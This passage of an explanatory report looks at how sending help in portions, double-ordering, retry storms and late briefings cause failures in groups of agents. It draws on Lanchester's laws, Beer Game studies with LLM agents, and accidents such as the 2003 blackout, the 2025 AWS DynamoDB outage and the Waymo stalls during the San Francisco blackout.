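The best-known mathematical argument for sending help all at once comes from warfare. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for a battle between two forces. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, presents them for R red units and G green units. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

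dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dG/dR = rR/(gG), so gG dG = rR dR

Integrating both sides gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

rR² − gG² = constant

Red wins if the constant is positive, because only green can then fall to zero, and green wins if it is negative. Each side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number of units, which is why this is called the square law. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 to green's 3, so according to the formula red wins with half its units left.

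Now suppose two equally effective sides have 100 units each. If both commit everything, 100² − 100² = 0 and they destroy each other. If one side commits 50 units, loses them and then commits the other 50, the opponent's remaining strength is:

after the first 50: 100² − 50² = 7,500, or about 87 units

after the second 50: 7,500 − 50² = 5,000, or about 71 units

Smaller portions make the defeat worse.

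| How one side commits its 100 units | Units the opponent has left |
|---|---|
| All together | 0 |
| Two portions of 50 | 71 |
| Four portions of 25 | 87 |
| Ten portions of 10 | 95 |

This calculation assumes that the opponent destroys each portion before the next arrives. If 25 of the first 50 units are still fighting when the second 50 join them, the opponent wins with 50 units left instead of 71.

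### When splitting costs nothing

The square law assumes that every unit can attack any enemy unit, that effectiveness never changes and that no unit retreats. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the equations also describe isolated sides without reinforcements, so the calculation above has to treat each arrival as the start of a new battle.

The law fits historical battles poorly. The same paper reports that simulations of particular battles have often differed from the recorded outcomes, partly because chance plays a large role. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a modified model predicted the forces' strength in the battles of Kursk and Iwo Jima more accurately than the plain square law. Their model is also more flexible in fitting the data, so its better fit does not prove that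 it describes combat correctly.

Lanchester also described a linear law. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) interprets it as a series of one-on-one duels. In a narrow pass, for example, only the soldiers at the front can fight, and the rest have to wait. At any moment, equal numbers from each side are fighting, so green loses r units for every g units that red loses. Dividing the two loss rates gives dG/dR = r/g, and integrating this gives the conserved quantity in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021):

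gG − rR = constant

If units on both sides are equally effective, the first 50 destroy 50 of the opponent's 100, and the second 50 destroy the rest. The battle is a draw, as it would be if all 100 had fought together.

Most groups of agents have no enemy, so neither law applies to them directly. For these groups, the effect of sending help in parts depends on whether the first part is used up before more arrives. The pile of wood is an extreme case, because fewer than four drones achieve nothing. Testing a large program is the opposite case. If five agents test some of its files now and five more join later, all their work counts, and making the first five wait would only waste time. A designer should therefore hold help back only when a small portion would be used up without much effect.

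### Ordering the same help twice

A coordinator who ignores help that is already on its way may send too much. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares this to a restaurant guest who is still hungry because the first dinner has not arrived, orders another every time the waiter passes, and ends up with a table covered with dinners.

Sterman studied this mistake with the Beer Distribution Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three order beer from the next player up the chain, and the factory decides how much to brew. Deliveries usually take several weeks. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other. They pay for each case in stock and twice as much for each case they owe a customer.

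Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. In 11 games with 44 players, the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with the same information. Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once.

Sterman found that this formula explained most of the variation in orders:

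order = expected demand + α(target − stock − β × goods on order)

α is the share of the shortage that a player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. The best value for both is 1, but the players' average β was 0.34.

A coordinator who needs ten more drones could make the same error when help takes four minutes to arrive. The table shows what happens if the coordinator tries to make up the whole shortage every minute.

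| Share of help on its way that the coordinator counts | Drones sent in each of the four minutes | Total sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 |
| 34% | 10, 6.6, 4.4, 2.9 | 24 |
| All | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 |

The extra drones leave some other part of the task short, which may then call for help itself.

Better information about demand does not fully solve the problem for people. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) repeated the game with players who all knew how demand was likely to vary. Orders still swung more widely further up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

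LLM agents produce it too. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, with 32 games for each team. The variance of orders rose by 74 to 82%, and the agents gave too little weight to goods already on the way. Replacing one agent above the retailer with a stronger model reduced that agent's costs but raised the total cost. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to self-interest, but the game rewarded each agent for reducing its own costs, so the agents may have just been following the goal they were given.

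When the agents could see one another's stock and unfilled orders, the average variance fell by 31 to 56%. The median fell by only 10 to 41%, which suggests that sharing this information mainly prevented games with extremely high variance.

In a similar study, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that figures for stock and goods on the way helped little and often made the swings worse, but sharing current customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38%. The two studies used different models and patterns of demand, so it is unclear why their results conflict. Whatever the reason, a designer can't assume that an agent will subtract help on its way just because it has the number. Ordinary software could do the subtraction instead. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a fixed rule that did so showed no significant bullwhip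 effect.

Long and colleagues also ran each game 30 times under identical conditions. Orders differed between runs, especially far up the chain, even when customers always bought four cases. Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not help, probably because the model kept repeating the same faulty reasoning. A spending limit cut costs by 25 to 41% for three of the models. Training one small model, Qwen-3 4B, on simulated supply chains lowered its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. Even before training, its costs were much lower than those of student teams.

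### When repeated requests keep a system down

Computers often resend a request if they get no answer in time. Each retry adds load, and enough of them can keep a service overloaded long after the original fault has gone. Engineers call this a metastable failure.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that receives 700 requests a second and can handle 1,000. Background work then reduces its capacity to 600, so a queue builds up. Users' programs time out and resend their requests, which raises the load to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded, so requests keep timing out and programs keep resending them.

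If every request can be retried once, this service is at risk whenever it normally receives more than 500 requests a second. At 450, retries could raise the load only to 900, and the queue would clear once capacity returned. Companies accept the risk because spare capacity costs money.

Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations by searching public incident reports. These included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures, and one outage at IBM lasted over three days. Because the researchers searched specifically for metastable failures, their collection does not show what share of all outages are of this kind. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a paper by Amazon engineers, describes such failures as rare but warns that they can spread between services that depend on each other.

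In over 55% of the cases, engineers recovered the system by directly reducing its load. In the example, the service could do this by accepting only 450 requests a second until the queue cleared. Adding capacity would also help, but only if enough were added. Capacity for another 300 requests a second would bring the total to 1,300, still below the load of 1,400, while another 500 would end the overload. Two additions of 250 would also end it, but later, and only if the first new servers kept running until the second were ready. If the first servers crashed under the load before then, the service would be in the same position as the planner sending drones one at a time.

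Engineers can also prevent the storm by limiting retries. If retries could add no more than 10% to normal traffic, the load would reach only 770, and the service would recover as soon as its capacity returned. Limits matter most when several layers repeat requests. If an orchestrator, a manager and a worker each try three times, one task can produce 27 attempts. Retries do fix many small faults, but Brooker (2021) notes that adding more retries can lower the daily error rate while making the system more vulnerable to a major outage, so an engineer who watches only the daily rate may add too many.

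These studies cover conventional software, but the same thing could happen to LLM agents. If an orchestrator keeps asking a slow agent whether it has finished, each request adds to the queue of messages that is delaying the agent.

### Helpers who need briefing

A helper that joins partway through a task often needs information that only the struggling agents have. Fred Brooks, who managed software projects at IBM, observed in 1975 that adding people to a late project makes it later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this to communication, which grows roughly with the square of the group's size. For example, doubling a group from four members to eight increases the number of pairs from 6 to 28.

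Suppose four agents have 60 agent-minutes of work left, which would take them 15 minutes. Four helpers are available, but each needs a five-minute briefing from one of the original agents, who can't do anything else during that time. The next table assumes that the work divides perfectly.

| How the helpers join | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| No helpers | 15 minutes |
| One every five minutes | 15 minutes |
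| All together, each with a separate briefing | 12.5 minutes |
| All together, with one briefing for all four | 10.6 minutes |

Helpers who arrive one at a time bring no benefit, because one of the original agents spends the whole time briefing them. Late help can even slow the work. With only 20 agent-minutes of work left, the original four agents would finish in 5 minutes, but briefing four helpers separately would increase that to 7.5 minutes.

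Helpers also can't speed up work that has to be done in sequence. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* applies Amdahl's law, which limits the speed-up from s agents to

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel. If p is one half, four agents are at most 1.6 times as fast as one, and eight are at most 1.8 times as fast.

No published experiment appears to have added agents to a group that was already failing and measured whether they helped. The closest experiments changed the size of a group before the work began, or replaced one agent with another partway through.

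*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared groups that started with 10 agents to groups that started with 20. Most of the larger groups finished more tasks, but nearly all had lower pipeline efficiency, which falls when agents are slow to process requests and submit finished work. Efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% with o3-mini. In *MonoScale* (2026), by contrast, expanding a pool from 10 to 20 agents raised accuracy on difficult exam questions from 19.9% to 23.4%. Each new agent joined between tasks and needed only one introduction, so no agent had to stop urgent work to brief it.

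The studies of replacement show that it is hard to brief a newcomer well. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) describes several ways to do it, including handing over the full record of the work, a summary, or only the files as the last agent left them. In *AgentBaton* (2026), one model took over from another after 30% or 75% of a programming task. When a stronger model took over, giving it the record as a log file generally worked at least as well as putting it all in the context window, and usually cost much less. When a weaker model took over, two of the three model families usually did better with the record in the context window.

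A briefing can also pass on the mistake that caused the trouble. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that long summaries of a failed attempt kept the next agent following the same faulty reasoning. The researchers instead passed on the edits to the program and let the new agent decide whether to trust them, which worked better than starting with nothing. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that the decisive mistake was usually adopting a wrong diagnosis. However, restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the expected success rate by seven percentage points, because some of those runs would have succeeded if left alone.

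Good records let helpers brief themselves. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) recommends a handover note with the progress so far, the files changed, the decisions made, the open questions and the reason for the task. The note may also suggest next steps, which the new agent is free to ignore. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), software replaced a programming agent if it crashed or showed no activity for over 30 minutes, up to ten times per game. The new agent worked out the situation from the saved files, without help from the old one.

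To test how added helpers affect a group, researchers could give many groups the same long task and overload one member of each group halfway through. Some groups would receive four helpers together, some would receive them one at a time, and others would receive none. Repeating the test with and without a good written record would show how much of the lost time comes from briefing the helpers.

### Sending enough help

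The planner in the valley could have avoided the failure without a better radio. Before sending South, it could have set a time, such as 10:10, for South to return or climb high enough to report. The planner could then have learned something from South's silence at 10:10 instead of 10:20. Without contact, South would also have known to stop pulling at that time, whatever the state of the road, and to keep enough charge to fly back.

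Once South is overdue, the planner needs current information before it commits its reserves. It could send one drone to look at the road from above the ridge, where its radio still works. If the drone also finds South, the two can compare what they have seen, and the planner can settle any disagreement before the other drones leave. If the planner can't wait, it should estimate how much help the task will need when the help arrives. For example, if blockages on this road typically need one more drone every ten minutes, and a report from 10:00 says that one is enough, the planner should send four to arrive at 10:30.

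The planner should also record each drone it sends, with its expected time of arrival, and subtract those drones from any later request. The record must drop drones that have failed or run out of power, or the planner will count on drones that will never arrive. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) proposes something similar for LLM agents, with a system that activates agents according to the workload, finds stalled agents and gives their tasks to others.

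Finally, the planner should hold its reserves until four drones can pull at the same time. They don't need to leave together, as long as all four are at the pile together for long enough to move it. If only three are available, the planner should keep them for other work and send the ambulance by the mountain road.

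## What accidents in automated systems show

In an accident, late information usually comes together with broken equipment, bad rules and human mistakes, so investigators have to separate these causes afterwards, whereas an experiment can vary one fault and hold everything else steady. Official reports or operators' own accounts help separate the causes in four cases: the North American blackout of 2003, the US stock-market crash of May 2010, and two failures in late 2025, one at Amazon's cloud-computing business and one in Waymo's fleet of driverless cars. A 2025 collision between US Navy drone boats is harder to use because the Navy declined to comment. None of these systems consisted of LLM agents, and in the blackout the agents that mattered most were people.

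### Silent alarms in an Ohio control room

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It started in Ohio, on lines run by FirstEnergy. AEP, a neighbouring company, received measurements from FirstEnergy's system, and so did MISO, the coordinator that monitored this part of the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the events of that afternoon.

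| Time | What was true | What FirstEnergy's operators believed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software has just stopped | No alarms, so nothing is wrong |
| 14:27 | A line shared with AEP fails and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32, but an operator dismisses the report |
| 14:54 | The backup computer has failed as well | Technicians know this but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and shuts down | No alarm, so the line is working |
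| 15:32 | A second major line does the same | Still no alarm |
| 15:42 | A third has just failed | The alarms are not working and the grid is in a precarious state |

Just before 15:05, the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 failures. After the first line failed, the industry's rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to make the grid safe again. The operators reported the alarm fault to the technicians 37 minutes after the line failed. At 16:06, lines and power plants across the region began to shut down one after another.

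The lost time mattered. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to AEP and MISO, so slow communication did not cause the delay. FirstEnergy's operators could have found the same measurements by searching their screens one by one, but they had no reason to think they needed to. Some of their instruments also showed old data as if it were current. The pens on several paper charts kept drawing a flat line at the last valid reading.

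The backup computer gave no protection because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there from the failed main computer. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians then restarted the main computer and believed they had repaired it, but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked.

MISO also had trouble with its state estimator, software that combines measurements from the whole region into one consistent model of the grid. At 12:15 the results stopped making sense because the model still showed a failed line as working. An analyst corrected the entry but forgot to switch the software's automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but by then a second line had failed. The model showed that line as working too, and a MISO operator wrongly insisted that it was. MISO confirmed the failure by telephoning a neighbouring coordinator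 at about 15:30, and the software returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

That second line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's area, yet one wrong entry about this distant line disabled the model for the whole region. The experiments did not reveal this drawback of the common operating picture. The software did at least give no answer rather than a wrong one.

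The case also counts against relying on compatible pictures alone. AEP and others had facts that FirstEnergy needed, knew whom to call, and made the calls. FirstEnergy's operators compared what they heard with their own outdated displays and discounted the calls. The programming agents that Khatua and colleagues studied failed in the same way, by carrying on as if they had never received their partner's message.

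Contingency analysis could have helped. Grid operators use it to predict what would happen if one more line or plant failed. The Task Force's simulations show that after the first line was lost, some further failures would have overloaded other lines. FirstEnergy did not routinely run this analysis and did not run it that afternoon. MISO could not run it without a working state estimator.

The 2003 blackout was not a fair test of central control. MISO received signals about FirstEnergy's failed lines, but its staff had to look up which line each signal belonged to, and they missed the failures. MISO also lacked full authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed the agreement granting it.

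The underlying problem was years of poor maintenance, during which FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space its lines needed. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to the decisions of the people and organisations responsible. MISO later completed its software, and the Task Force called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties.

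### A delayed program and a deleted address

The best evidence that delay alone can start a major failure comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Its database service, DynamoDB, depends on DNS, the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the latest plan into effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong late on 19 October 2025, with the two Enactors involved labelled A and B here:

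1. Enactor A checks that its plan is newer than the one in use. It is, so A starts to apply it, but meets unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner writes many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applies one of them.
3. B begins a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
4. A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces B's plan with its own old one, relying on the check from step 1.
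5. B's clean-up deletes A's plan. That plan is now in use, so all of the addresses disappear.

A acted on a check that had been correct but had since become stale, and its write destroyed newer work. This required no machine failure, and no message contained an error. Yang and colleagues describe the same combination of stale read and lost update in LLM agents, but here it occurred in ordinary software.

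A lock alone would not have prevented it. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a later talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, the Enactors already had a locking mechanism, and the delays arose while they waited for the lock. A lock stops two programs from writing at once but does not check whether the one that waited still has current information. To check that, A would have had to compare plan numbers again when it wrote, much as a fencing token lets a receiver reject a late order.

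Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 02:25, about two and a half hours after the failure began. But the disruption continued until 14:20, so about four-fifths of it came after the original fault was fixed.

One reason was overload. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and must renew it every few minutes. The leases had expired during the outage, and the software now had so many to replace that each attempt timed out and went back into the queue, as in a retry storm. At 04:14 engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the managing computers, which cleared the queues, and by 05:28 every server had a lease again.

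The backlog then caused a different mistake. New virtual servers started before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks failed even when the equipment was working. The system removed working equipment from service, restored it when a later check succeeded, and then removed it again. In effect, the software treated slow parts as broken ones, and the difficulty of telling the two apart is central to the FLP theorem. The cycle ended when engineers switched off automatic removal at 09:36.

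AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, restrict incoming work when queues grow, and test recovery on a large scale. Only the shutdown concerns the stale check. The other changes concern the failures that followed, where a rule that works for one late server does harm when thousands are late at once.

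### Hundreds of cars with the same question

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

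According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city supervisors in March 2026 that the cars had little trouble early in the blackout. The delay developed later, as the blackout lasted into the evening and requests built up.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's filing to the state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area and counted 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these, so up to 64 may have needed someone to fetch the car. A stopped car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold. Waymo suspended its service at 17:55, but reports of problems peaked between 18:00 and 20:00 because the suspension did not move the cars already stuck.

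Each car could detect the dark signal in front of it and had a rule for crossing, but it had no information that signals were dark across the whole district. Sharing that one fact with every car could have made many of the requests unnecessary. As its main remedy, Waymo now sends information about regional outages to the entire fleet so that cars can cross with fewer hesitations. The company has published no figures on how well this works.

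The case also shows most clearly the risk of sending routine decisions to one place. If 800 cars each request help once every 400 minutes on average, the centre receives two requests a minute. If a blackout makes each car request help every 20 minutes, the centre receives 40 a minute. A designer who plans for independent requests will have far too few staff when one event prompts them all, and the surge grows with the number of cars.

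The delay that stopped the cars came from a rule requiring confirmations. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was young, and says they worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). The city's filing supports his view by describing an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

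Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency crews. At the March hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that they rely too much on those crews to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

### Old prices in a falling market

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Trading programs were reading prices of very different ages at the time, so the crash might seem to be an example of harm from delay.

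During the Flash Crash, public price quotations from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) for 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more for over five minutes from 14:44, according to official findings reported by ForexLive (2010). Customers who paid for the exchange's private feeds received the same quotations after an average of 0.008 seconds. Traders therefore saw different prices for the same share. ai-CIO's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash* reports that the exchange did not notice the delays until it reviewed the data afterwards.

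Exchanges also disagreed about whether NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, was usable. Under a rule called self-help, an exchange may stop sending orders to another that responds too slowly. Slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010), the US regulators of shares and futures, list when four exchanges did this to Arca. Nasdaq acted first, at 14:37, and the last of the four acted at 14:51, so for 14 minutes some of them treated Arca as working and others did not.

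The regulators traced the start of the crash to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, rather than to delay. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would offer 900 in the next, and if 50,000 did, it would offer 4,500. Volume rises even when other programs are only passing the same contracts back and forth, so the program could sell faster without any increase in real demand. Perfectly fresh data would not have prevented this, because the rule ignored price.

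The crash partly caused the late quotations, because they came during record traffic. They may have made the crash worse by leading brokers to chase offers that no longer existed, but these figures don't measure how much. The crash is therefore better evidence about bad rules than about late information.

The main change was a new set of pauses in trading whenever a single share's price moves too far, which the head of the SEC described in testimony to Congress soon afterwards. A pause helps whether the cause is a bad selling rule, because it limits the damage, or late prices, because it gives them time to catch up. The SEC later found that NYSE had broken SEC rules over a longer period by sending data to private customers before sending it to the public feed.

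### A collision that nobody has explained

The Navy's drone boat collision looks like the closest match to the drones in the valley. During a test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials worked on a software fault, a second boat from a different maker ran into it. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as arriving at high speed. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

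The evidence doesn't show whether the moving boat had an outdated position for the stalled one. Reuters cites one unnamed person who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software that controlled them. Such a breakdown could be a late message, a lost one, or a command that the boat misread. Alternatively, the moving boat may have detected the stalled one and failed to steer away. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. Reuters reports that the Pentagon paused a contract with a supplier of control software, but no cause has been published, and the pause alone doesn't identify the fault.

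### Which laboratory failures have appeared in the field

Several failures from the experiments and proofs have clear counterparts in these cases.

| Failure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| An agent acts on a check that has become stale | AWS, when an old plan replaced a newer one |
| Messages arrive faster than the receiver can process them | Waymo's remote staff; probably NYSE's public prices |
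| A correct message arrives and the receiver ignores it | The blackout, when operators discounted phone calls |
| One group knows something important and does not mention it | The blackout, when technicians did not tell the operators |
| Software mistakes a slow part for a broken one | AWS's health checks |
| Repeated attempts keep a system overloaded | AWS's server leases |

The third and fourth rows describe people, so they confirm that the failures matter in real work, but they don't show that LLM agents will fail in these ways as often as in the laboratory.

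Other failures do not appear in these cases. No group of programs arrived at a false belief by exchanging messages, as LLM agents did in the tests by Xie and colleagues. No broken link produced two leaders, although AWS's Enactors came close, since each could change the addresses without the others' agreement. No group of machines overshot because its members adjusted to one another too late, and none wasted its reserves by sending them one at a time. Four or five accidents are far too few to show that these failures are rare.

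Designers can also misunderstand their own systems. AWS's software had a hidden flaw that could make its check fail after a long delay, and Waymo relied on a precaution that had worked in smaller outages but failed in a large one.

### What accident reports leave out

The public learns about only some accidents. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has a broad and significant effect. If an old plan overwrote a new one and another program repaired it within a second, no outsider would hear of it. Published cases therefore overrepresent errors that spread and cannot show what share of stale reads cause harm.

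San Francisco's figures suggest that much can go unrecorded. Using emergency calls, complaints and staff reports, the city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars on the day of the blackout, while Waymo counted 1,593 stops. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one incident may involve several cars and many stops probably caused no trouble. But the city calls its records a serious undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first declined to give the number of stalled cars. The company later released the totals but claimed confidentiality for details of where each stop happened and how long it lasted.

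Successes are even less likely to be recorded. On other days, a neighbour's phone call may well have alerted a control room in time, but investigators had no reason to write a report about it. Without those cases for comparison, nobody can calculate how much a second source of information reduces the risk. The accidents also provide no comparison of two designs under the same conditions. The closest is the Task Force's simulation of the Ohio grid, in which restoring one lost power plant removed the worst overloads. The simulation tested the electrical system, so it cannot show whether the operators would have acted differently with working alarms.

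The cause assigned to an accident also depends on who assigns it. NERC would attribute the blackout to organisations, while an engineer could truthfully attribute it to a stalled program. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary that attributes the Navy collision to AI malfunctions and omits the human error that Reuters' source described. Counts of causes from such a database would partly reflect how the people and programs that filled it in tend to assign them.
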